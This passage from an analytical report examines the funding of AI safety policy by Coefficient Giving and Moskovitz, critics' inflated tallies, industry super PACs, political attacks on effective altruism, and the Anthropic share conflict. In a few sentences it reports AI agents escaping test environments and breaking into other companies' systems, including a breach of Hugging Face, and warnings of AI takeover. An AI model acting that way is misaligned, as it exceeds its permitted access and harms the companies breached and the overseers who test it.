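Adelstein raised a related objection, that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers billionaires talk about. He is sympathetic to the donors and cited no survey, so his remark alone is weak evidence. But Sacks himself later gave an explanation that didn't involve philanthropy. In June 2026, after leaving the White House, he said that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to own half of the big AI companies appealed even to conservatives. According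 to Fortune (2026), he blamed AI chief executives who had hyped the technology's risks without explaining its benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently withdrawn their own warnings of a jobs apocalypse. An AI chief executive's warning about jobs probably reaches more people than a think tank's report on existential risk.

Some groups do pay for publicity of the kind Sacks described. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarised a Washington Post investigation from April 2026, which found that ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation were working with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligent AI. The videos were about human extinction or subjugation, not jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving had declined to comment, and that Sacks, who still blamed the "Doomer Industrial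 Complex" for consumers' attitudes, had recently launched an AI super PAC. The influencer campaign fits his accusation much better than a grant for laboratory research, but it could explain the polls he cited in 2025 only if it had reached a large audience before they were taken.

### What the published totals include

Weiss-Blatt has published three main totals. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, produced a much larger one in *The $43 Billion Machine*.

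| Tally | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt, end of 2023 | About $500 million | Grants since 2014 for existential risk from AI, with research and policy together |
| Weiss-Blatt, by November 2025 | More than $1 billion | The same kinds of grants, plus $665 million for the Future of Life Institute |
| Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | $2.879 billion | About $2.034 billion from Coefficient Giving, the rest from other funders |
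| Bull Moose Project, 2026 | $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged | Grants for many causes, political donations and future gifts |

Weiss-Blatt calculated the 2023 total by adding up grants listed on funders' websites and in two public databases of donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. The rest came from the Tallinn-financed Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, a small effective altruist grantmaker. She left out grants for work on labour markets, fairness, privacy and disinformation, so her Techdirt total is a reasonable estimate of what these funders spent on existential risk. The total includes technical research, so it doesn't measure what they spent on influencing people.

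The psychologist Steven Pinker used the same half a billion dollars to make a different criticism, saying it could have saved 100,000 lives, at $5,000 each, if the donors had spent it on malaria. Including technical research in the total makes sense for Pinker's argument, though not for Sacks's, because the money spent on research could have bought bed nets instead.

The total passed $1 billion when the Future of Life Institute's $665 million was added. In a post on X bookmarked in *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that neither her $500 million summary nor another of $883 million had included that money. Adding it gives $1.165 billion and $1.548 billion, which she gave as $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute accounts for 57 percent of the lower total. The $665 million was a cryptocurrency gift the institute received from Buterin, not money it had spent, and none of it came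 from Moskovitz. A researcher who later adds the grants the institute makes from that gift would count the same dollars twice.

The figure for October 2026 is different because Coefficient Giving supplied about 71 percent of it. The funder's commitments to AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of Coefficient Giving's share of the tally therefore probably dates from after Sacks's accusation.

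The outside estimate of $1 billion for AI in 2026 was therefore about right, though it had looked too high. Adding the money for GiveWell's charities and the more than $150 million that Coefficient Giving had already committed to biosecurity brings its total for the year to over $2.15 billion, not counting its other causes.

### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

About 86 percent of the Bull Moose Project's headline total, or $37.8 billion, is money that nobody has given away yet. It consists largely of pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders to donate 80 percent of their wealth. If all of it came from those pledges, the founders' combined fortune would be about $47 billion, most of it in Anthropic shares, whose value changes quickly. A pledge to donate wealth also does not commit the donor to spending it on AI policy.

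The $37.8 billion is a stock of wealth and the $5.9 billion is spending over many years, so adding them produces a total with no clear meaning. TNW described a model of future giving by people made rich by AI, in which donors pay out 10 percent of their philanthropic assets each year. At that rate, $37.8 billion would yield $3.78 billion a year for all the causes the founders choose. That would still be very large by the standards of this field, and critics have good reason to ask where it will go, though their question concerns future giving.

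Coefficient Giving accounts for $3.9 billion of the money that the Bull Moose Project described as already deployed, but more than half of that must have gone to causes unrelated to AI. Semafor earlier reported a total of more than $330 million for Open Philanthropy's work on future AI models. Adding $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 gives about $850 million. Even with $1 billion for the whole of 2026, the sum is only about $1.85 billion.

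The group has described the money inconsistently. The summary puts "combined political giving" at more than $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, with nearly all of it going to Democrats. Yet Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, wrote that the donors had spent the full $6 billion in support of Democrats and left-wing causes. That description counts even bed nets for children in Malawi as support for those causes. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the New York Post then reported the $611 million as gifts to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations, so a reader could take the figure for campaign donations or for research grants.

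Like the Bull Moose Project, Pirate Wires combined different causes in its total, reporting that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes that year, about a third of it in AI grants.

Tallies like these can also count the same money more than once. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), the charity evaluator GiveWell expected its grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion, helped by the commitment from Coefficient Giving. Adding the two organisations' grants for 2026 would count much of that money twice, once when Coefficient Giving committed it and again when GiveWell passed it on. AI safety funders also give to one another, so a tally limited to AI can contain the same error.

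### From $2.034 billion to policy

Coefficient Giving does not publish how much of its AI money goes to policy, but its other figures allow a rough estimate, starting from the $2.034 billion in Weiss-Blatt's latest tally.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's share of the tally | | $2,034 million |
| Grants expected in the last quarter of 2026 | $250 million | $1,784 million |
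| Possible transfers and duplicates | $185 million | $1,599 million |
| Technical research, at 39 percent | $625 million | $974 million |
| Other work that is not policy, at 50 to 80 percent | $487 million to $779 million | $195 million to $487 million |

The deduction for projected grants assumes that Weiss-Blatt counted the funder's $1 billion target for the whole of 2026. That would explain the size of her figure, since grants up to the end of 2025 total only about $850 million. If the funder spends evenly over the year, a quarter of the target, or $250 million, was still unspent in October. If she counted only grants already made, this deduction should not be made.

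Some of the money she counted may also pay for work that has not happened yet, because funders usually announce the full value of a multi-year grant. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research. The estimate includes these commitments, so it somewhat overstates spending to date.

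The funder's published figures limit how much transfers and duplicates could have inflated the count. The figures of $330 million, $168 million, $351 million and $1 billion add up to $1.849 billion, $185 million less than Weiss-Blatt's total. Grants that appear under both Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving could explain the gap. Money that went to another grantmaker and appears again in that grantmaker's column could also explain it, although that error would mostly inflate the combined $2.879 billion.

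Policy grants could also account for the gap. Coefficient Giving says its AI totals cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and it doesn't mention policy. Outsiders who added up its published grants for 2025 reached about $400 million, $49 million more than its own figure. If all of the $185 million was for policy, the top of the range rises from $487 million to $672 million.

The share for technical research is more certain, at least for recent years. Coefficient Giving put $46 million into technical safety in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, a total of $203 million out of $519 million, or 39 percent. The table applies that share to every year. The true share for 2026 may be higher, because that year's grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It was the funder's largest AI safety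 grant up to that point.

This leaves $974 million for everything other than technical research: courses for students, career advice, conferences, forecasting, computer security, think tanks, fellowships in government and advocacy. A critic could fairly argue that all of this influences policy in the long run, since a student taking a course today may advise a senator in five years. On that very broad definition, policy influence accounts for just under half of the $2.034 billion.

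A narrower definition would include only work aimed at governments or at public opinion about rules for AI. The 20 to 50 percent range for this work is a judgement, not a figure from the funder. Grants to well-known recipients suggest that the lower end is close to a reasonable minimum. Open Philanthropy gave about $155 million to just four of them: $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about $32 million to RAND (excluding biosecurity), nearly $15 million to Horizon, and $11.5 million to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

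Policy spending therefore plausibly totals $200 million to $500 million over more than a decade, and perhaps $700 million if the funder's published totals leave out most policy grants. That is easily enough to shape a small field of think tanks and fellowships. It is between a tenth and a third of Coefficient Giving's share of the latest tally. Spending on publicity aimed at ordinary people, which Sacks complained about, must be smaller still.

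### What AI companies and investors spend

A fair comparison needs money from the same period and for the same purpose. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $194 million to AI work other than technical research. If the same 20 to 50 percent of that was for policy, the policy amount was between $39 million and $97 million. Adding the $49 million that appears only in the outside estimate brings the upper figure to about $146 million.

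In the same year, Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation, raised $125 million, about as much as the highest estimate of what the largest AI safety philanthropy spent on policy. It took money from Andreessen Horowitz, the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, according to news reports collected by Pixel Envy. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* had reported more than $100 million in commitments when the effort began.

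A super PAC can punish a member of Congress at the next election, whereas charitable grants can pay a specialist's salary for years, which may matter more when an agency is drafting a technical rule. Moskovitz's personal donations are more like the super PAC's money. The Bull Moose Project put them at $135 million, but its summary gave no time period, and it did not separate AI-related donations from his other political giving.

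The industry also pays for publicity. Build American AI, an advocacy group connected to Leading the Future, launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that a marketing agency working for the group was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. An agency employee told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly, which is close to what Sacks had accused effective altruists of doing.

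Some company money is on the other side from Sacks. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards and aimed to raise at least $50 million. In July 2026 Amodei gave it another $1 million, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Adding these sums to Coefficient Giving's would narrow the gap between the two camps, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules and Coefficient Giving is a philanthropy.

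Lobbying spending is harder to compare because a company's federal reports list the subjects it lobbied on but give only one total. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that concerned AI. The Center for AI Policy's total was under half a million dollars, all of it for AI.

Coefficient Giving prefers to compare AI safety with other causes, and has pointed out that philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023. The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that the sums are unusual for a global risk, but it doesn't address the complaint that so much of the money comes from one source. Many large foundations fund climate work, and none supplies 71 percent of it.

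When Open Philanthropy first funded the Georgetown centre, the AI industry had no super PAC of its own, and few companies lobbied on the risks of advanced models. Philanthropy probably had an outsized influence on how policymakers in Washington first thought about those risks. By the time Sacks accused Open Philanthropy of buying public opinion, its opponents were raising comparable sums.

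## Attacks by industry groups, the Trump administration and Congress in 2026

In 2026 the argument over Coefficient Giving became part of an election campaign. Technology investors funded a super PAC to defeat candidates who wanted stricter AI rules, and the head of its sister organisation told reporters that a rich network was spreading "AI doomerism". Starting in June, Republicans in Congress asked federal agencies to investigate who was funding opposition to AI. In September the Pentagon attacked effective altruism by name.

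### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million and a plan to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation, according to Moore's *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (2025). It followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent aggressively on elections and lobbying for several years to hold off tighter oversight, as Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes.

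Moore named OpenAI as one of the backers. The Intercept later analysed election records and attributed much of the money to an OpenAI executive and to investors in the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The executive is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whose donations are not OpenAI's. Critics of Coefficient Giving often blur the same distinction by treating Moskovitz's donations as Coefficient Giving grants.

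Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written a bill to regulate AI. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. The totals can't show whether the spending caused his defeat, and he told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But any state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that a later run for Congress could draw similar spending.

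By 26 October the network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, though it reported $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group alleges broke federal disclosure rules. Such money is harder to trace because a filing may show only the company's name. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

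Nathan Leamer, executive director of the network's advocacy group, Build American AI, told the New York Post that a "huge ecosystem" was promoting doomerism "with zero regard for the consequences", chiefly that America would fall behind in the AI race. The Post printed his remark alongside the Bull Moose Project's totals and described "a tight network of donors" with Coefficient Giving at its centre. Pixel Envy pointed out that the Post did not disclose who funds Leamer's group. The Post also did not report that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and has financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million.

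Coefficient Giving is a convenient target for this campaign. Polls on SB 1047 suggested that many voters like the idea of AI safety rules, so attacking the rules themselves carries some risk. It is easy to present the same rules to Republicans as the project of Moskovitz, a billionaire and one of the country's biggest Democratic donors.

Opponents of Leading the Future have also made serious accusations. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a page by organisers of a ChatGPT boycott, alleges that the super PAC ran a fake X account called "Jonathan Doomer", which called for political violence in order to discredit activists, and that it funded a news site whose reporters were AI systems. If the first allegation is true, the industry invented some of the extremism it blames on AI safety groups. However, the evidence QuitGPT offers is a post on X by another activist group, and QuitGPT is asking politicians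 to pledge to refuse the super PAC's money, so the claim needs better support.

### Public First and the question of electoral money

Public First Action, also called Public First, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that backs candidates from both parties who favour safeguards on AI. It planned to work through two super PACs. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

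Public First's best-known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million, so campaign finance reformers don't regard it as a citizens' group opposing the industry. The Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms, and it listed Anthropic alongside OpenAI, Brockman and Marc Andreessen. In its view, all of them were trying to elect candidates who would adopt their preferred policies.

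If Coefficient Giving paid for any of this, the money probably came from its 501(c)(4), the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Public First would not have to name the fund as a donor. The gift would eventually become public because the Action Fund would have to list it in its own tax return, but the 2026 return will not be due until 2027.

There is no known evidence that Coefficient Giving gave money to Public First or paid for other electoral work on AI. The known gifts to Public First come from Anthropic and its chief executive. Moskovitz's personal donations to Democrats are separate, but they are large enough to make some people doubt Coefficient Giving's neutrality even if it spends nothing on elections.

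### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The reaction grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

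Hubinger's post appeared when Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Some people thought it was a blunder, and others a calculated use of fear as marketing. Axios pointed out that neither explanation was necessary, since prominent figures in the field had said similar things for years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, has estimated the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 percent.

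Coxon then gave interviews. On 9 September he told Bret Baier of Fox News that there was "no other choice but to cooperate internationally", and warned that self-improving AI systems might be able to take over the world by the end of the decade. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a conservative commentary, listed TIME, NBC News and Variety among the other outlets that had covered him. It said his "pitch" was clearly for governments to regulate AI, at home and abroad, and to slow it down.

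Six days after the interview, Fox News published *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), which connected Moskovitz's funding to what critics called a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy. Mizell wrote that Coefficient Giving was planning a $1 billion push on AI. That figure matches the funder's own target for 2026. The critics' claim of coordination needs evidence that the network's members planned something together.

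The fullest attempt to supply that evidence for Coxon came out the same day. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon was no ordinary programmer who had taken fright at his own work. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, and he made his case in several steps:

- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds.
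- In 2022 he received $20,159 from a Good Ventures scholarship programme for people working on the long-term future, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits.
- 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that Open Philanthropy funded, had for years encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.
- Coxon went to work at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned when the news would have the greatest effect.

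Goertzel conceded that the sum was "online gossip at this point", because he could not find public records of individual recipients. It should be possible to check the sum against Good Ventures' tax returns.

If the scholarship is real, it would show that Coxon had moved in effective altruist circles before he worked on large models, so any account of a sudden conversion would need correcting. It would not show that anyone at Coefficient Giving knew about his resignation, let alone planned it. Coxon would have received the money about four years before he resigned, and he then worked for three years at OpenAI, where a single year's salary would have been much larger. According to the account Goertzel repeats, he also left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, which is expensive to do shortly before a company goes public.

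The point about career advice is stronger. If a funder pays for years of advice to take jobs at AI companies, it will probably change who works there, and some of those people will later speak out. The funder can have this influence without knowing who they are. Goertzel's claim of a "well orchestrated" media strategy is much more specific, and he cited the timing and Coxon's connections as evidence, but no message, plan or payment.

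### The Pentagon and effective altruism

In mid-September a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) presented these remarks, along with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement about the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", as part of wider criticism from the Trump administration.

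Hegseth had posted his statement seven months earlier, on 27 February, as Peacock (2026) recorded in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*. It concerned a contract with Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon wanted to use for every lawful purpose, without the company's restrictions. Hegseth had given Anthropic until that Friday to agree or lose $200 million, according to Angelo (2026) in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*. When Anthropic refused, he accused it of "duplicity" and of trying to strong-arm the military while hiding behind effective altruist language.

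None of the three statements, as reported, mentions Coefficient Giving or Moskovitz. They are relevant because "effective altruism" had become a label for very different people and organisations. A company that restricts military use of its models, a foundation that funds safety research and a researcher who resigns in alarm have different aims and sometimes oppose one another, but an attack on the label affects them all. Coefficient Giving funds much of the movement, so it probably suffers more from the label than most.

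Nolan and Forlini attributed the administration's hostility to AI rules to fears that the US would fall behind China and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI companies had lifted. They also explained why effective altruism makes an easy political target. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 70 percent leaned left, about 69 percent were men, and the average age was 32. They wrote that opponents of regulation were using the language of the culture war to discredit public anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation.

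Judging by that month, the attacks had little success in Congress. On 16 September, at about the time of the Pentagon's post, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to the chamber's leaders to ask for guardrails on AI. They wrote that Congress had a "singular opportunity" to respond to "warning shots" before a real catastrophe, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

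Polling was also discouraging for the administration. Nolan and Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggested that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign against effective altruism began. That may be true, but one poll can't show a trend, and Pew's question about concern and excitement is too different for comparison. Even if concern did rise, the campaign was competing with a resignation post that had more than 110 million views, warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and news of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

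The poll weakens Sacks's theory that philanthropic money explains the public's fears. Axios observed that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres well before extinction entered the mainstream debate. Two employees of an AI company later made extinction a popular subject.

### The charge about Anthropic shares

Critics have also argued since 2023 that Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic gives him and his philanthropy a financial interest in rules that help the company. They now say that Good Ventures holds Anthropic stock, so the funder's budget grows whenever Anthropic does.

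Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the biggest stock market listing ever, raising more than $80 billion. The New York Times reported that day that the couple's stake was worth billions. According to the extract in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, the couple had moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit.

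It is plausible but not established that Good Ventures owns the shares. If it does, its 2025 tax return should show them, because private foundations have to report their investments. If the shares went to a 501(c)(4) instead, the public might learn much less, and the money could pay for unlimited lobbying and some electoral work. Levine's refusal to name the nonprofit leaves that possibility open, and it was an odd choice for people whose critics already accuse them of secrecy.

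Moving the shares to a nonprofit addresses the accusation of personal greed, because the couple can't lawfully take the profits back for themselves. The transfer was a stronger commitment than Moskovitz's 2023 promise that the returns would go to philanthropy, but it came late, since the couple still owned the shares throughout the 2024 fight over SB 1047.

It does not remove the other conflict of interest. If the stake is worth $4 billion and a new law makes Anthropic 1 percent more valuable, the nonprofit has $40 million more to give away, or about 2 percent of Coefficient Giving's likely total giving for 2026. That would tempt few people to support a policy they thought mistaken, but a much larger change in Anthropic's value could affect what the couple can fund for decades.

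Moskovitz answered the charge on the day of the listing. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the New York Times, and added that Anthropic and every other company at the frontier "should slow down and stop racing". He had posted similar worries on social media before. He had also served as an observer on Anthropic's board, which let him attend meetings but not vote.

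Few large investors respond to a company's listing by telling it to slow down, so the statement is meaningful, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic had already set its share price, so he could no longer affect how much it raised. He also asked every company to slow down together, and a general slowdown might benefit a company that is already among the leaders.

To show that the shares influence Coefficient Giving's work, a critic would first need to know which nonprofit holds them and whether Coefficient Giving can spend the proceeds. The critic would then need to find funding decisions that are hard to explain except by Anthropic's interests, such as supporting a rule that hurts Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic and does little for safety, or cutting a grantee's funding after it criticised the company. Emails in which a grantmaker weighed the effect on Anthropic's value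 would be stronger evidence, but critics have not published anything of this kind.

The grantees' record is mixed. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A critic could point out that Coefficient Giving's money had paid for an inquiry into Anthropic's main competitor. But *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August, 51 House Democrats wrote to both companies to ask how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, and called for hearings. A reasonable test of the charge would be whether Coefficient Giving's grantees examine Anthropic as closely as they examine OpenAI.

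The charge about the shares is also hard to reconcile with the one about Coxon. His post accused Anthropic of recklessness just before the company went public, so a funder that wanted Anthropic's shares to rise had reason to keep him quiet. Both charges make sense only if talk of extinction makes Anthropic's products sound powerful and pleases investors. Some people thought Hubinger's post was marketing of that sort, but it would have been a strange risk to take with the largest share sale in history.

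The argument also extends beyond Moskovitz. Stan reported that as much as $40 billion a year in new philanthropy depended on two listings, and Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. Many AI safety organisations may therefore hope for grants from people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares, and be careful not to offend them, even if the organisations own no stock themselves. This applies even to grantees that have never received money from Coefficient Giving, and it will be harder to fix than one couple's conflict of interest.

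### Senator Cruz's letter about a British think tank

Congress had the power to demand answers to some of these questions, but the closest it had come to scrutinizing the funder was still Cruz's 2024 letter to RAND. Cruz wrote another letter about AI policy later that year, on a different subject, though people sometimes count it as part of the same scrutiny.

On 21 November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland to ask about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the UK government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz thought the Centre might have broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires anyone doing political work in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or other "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published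 the letter, and Business Day (2024) ran a Reuters report on it in early December, headlined *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence*.

Cruz said the Centre had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at the Senate's AI Insight Forum and joined a government consortium on AI safety, and that its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington. He added that it "seems to have helped shape" draft federal guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which cited its work several times. To show that it was foreign, he pointed to its British headquarters, its mostly foreign directors and an American branch that consisted of a virtual office in New York.

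These facts show that the Centre was British and that it tried to influence American policy. But the law applies only to someone who acted as an agent, either at a foreign principal's request or under its direction, or with a foreign principal paying for most of the work. Cruz called the Centre a "principal of a foreign agent" but concluded that the Centre should register, although the law places that duty on the agent. He might have had a better case against individual staff, who could have been agents of a foreign organisation when they lobbied in Washington. His evidence that the British government controlled the Centre was thin, consisting mostly of research collaborations and a shared conference.

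The Centre had also received grants from Open Philanthropy, which Cruz did not mention in the letter. Mentioning them would not have helped his case, because money from an American philanthropy makes it less likely that a foreign government was paying for most of the Centre's work. He accused the Centre of caring about unemployment and inequality and of focusing on "left-wing social policy". Two years later, critics usually complained that such groups cared too much about human extinction.

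Cruz gave the Justice Department until 12 December to hand over any registration documents and its correspondence with the Centre. As a minority senator, he could not compel it to comply. His party took control of the Senate in January 2025, and he became chairman of the committee. In April the committee wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with federal grants, about Biden's executive order on AI and complained about the Forum's promotion of diversity principles in AI. The letter was not addressed to RAND or Open Philanthropy, the subjects of the earlier controversy over the order.

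### The letters about Chinese influence

Republicans' letters about AI in 2026 had a different target, Neville Roy Singham, an American entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing groups. Republicans have long alleged that he works closely with the Chinese Communist Party. Lawmakers feared that he, and China more generally, were stirring up opposition to data centres.

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) tracks inquiries into American nonprofits, and its *Congressional Investigations* lists four sets of these letters. A fifth comes from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026).

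| Date in 2026 | From | To | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | House Energy and Commerce Committee | The president's science advisers and the FBI | Foreign campaigns against AI infrastructure |
| 10 June | Senator Tom Cotton | Justice Department | China, Singham and data centres |
| 21 July | Rep. Lance Gooden and five colleagues | Justice Department | Foreign money in AI advocacy |
| 10 September | House Science Committee | Sierra Club, 350.org and others | Foreign influence on AI and energy policy |
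| 23 September | House Ways and Means Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Internal Revenue Service | Tax-exempt groups and data centres |

Gooden's letter comes closest to Coefficient Giving's field. He and his colleagues asked the Justice Department to check whether any organisation that campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent. Coefficient Giving's grantees have worked on export controls for years, but the six members were worried about Chinese and Russian state media arguing against the controls, which many effective altruists want kept or tightened. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, the congressman who would later advertise for an AI fellow that autumn, also signed the letter.

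Most of the letters drew on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and some also cited OpenAI's account of covert Chinese influence operations. The letters' questions were about foreign donors. Moskovitz and Tuna are American, so even thorough answers would probably reveal nothing about them.

No entry in the tracker, which goes back to March 2023, names Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. The tracker omits Gooden's letter, Cruz's letter to RAND and the House Science Committee's 2023 letter to NIST, so an inquiry could also be missing. But a subpoena or committee investigation of the largest AI safety funder would have made news, and Fox News and the Bull Moose Project would very likely have mentioned it.

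Republican committees had been investigating rich American donors since 2025, and had written to the Gates Foundation, the Ford Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, the Open Society Foundations and Bloomberg Philanthropies. The concerns raised about Bloomberg closely resembled those of Horizon's critics. In July 2025 the House Oversight Committee asked New York University about a centre that Bloomberg helped to fund and that placed fellows in the offices of state attorneys general. The committee thought the arrangement raised ethical concerns and let Michael Bloomberg bypass legislatures, and it noted that the fellows worked only for Democrats.

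That last detail may help to explain why Congress did not investigate Horizon and its funder. Horizon had more fellows in Republican congressional offices than in Democratic ones, and an investigation would have embarrassed members of the majority who had hosted them. Many Republicans also shared the funder's worries about AI. A few days before the Pentagon's post, senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face in separate inquiries, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). These explanations are guesses, since nobody in Congress has said why there was no investigation of Horizon or its funder.

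Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take over the committees, with their power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of what members have said they will investigate. Its headings include AI companies, Nvidia, data centres and the White House's ties to industry, but none covers the philanthropies that fund AI safety. After that date, Republicans will still be able to write letters about Coefficient Giving, as Cruz did about RAND, but its staff won't have to answer them.

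## Grants for journalism about AI

Of Open Philanthropy's grants, those to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism probably come closest to what Sacks described. Tarbell is a San Francisco nonprofit that trains reporters to cover AI and pays them while they work at established news organisations, including Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian, NBC News and The Verge. Critics say a funder with views on AI policy is buying coverage. Tarbell replies that the newsrooms' editors control the work and that it discloses its donors.

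### Tarbell's donors and fellows

Open Philanthropy's first grant for the fellowship, in September 2023, went to another nonprofit, Training for Good. Open Philanthropy originally recorded it as $575,000, and Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* lists a later figure of $999,000. The money came from a programme to build the community of people working on global catastrophic risks, and the funder evidently hoped the fellowship would help that cause.

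Tarbell has since received much more money. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in gifts from 2022 to 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of that, or 89 percent, in five grants. Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million, the EA Infrastructure Fund $593,000 and the Future of Life Institute $150,000.

Fellows in the 2025 class took a ten-week course and then spent nine months in a newsroom, with a stipend of up to $50,000 from Tarbell. The class had 16 fellows, up from seven the year before, so the stipends cost at most $800,000. Host newsrooms get a reporter almost free, which appeals to an industry that keeps cutting jobs. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its fellow started.

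Tarbell says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Its recruitment notices on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, fit that description less well. Tarbell's ideal applicants for the 2025 class were concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. A year later, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* described ideal applicants only as "thinking deeply" about the implications of transformative AI, but it still listed the chance to "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" as a reason to go into journalism.

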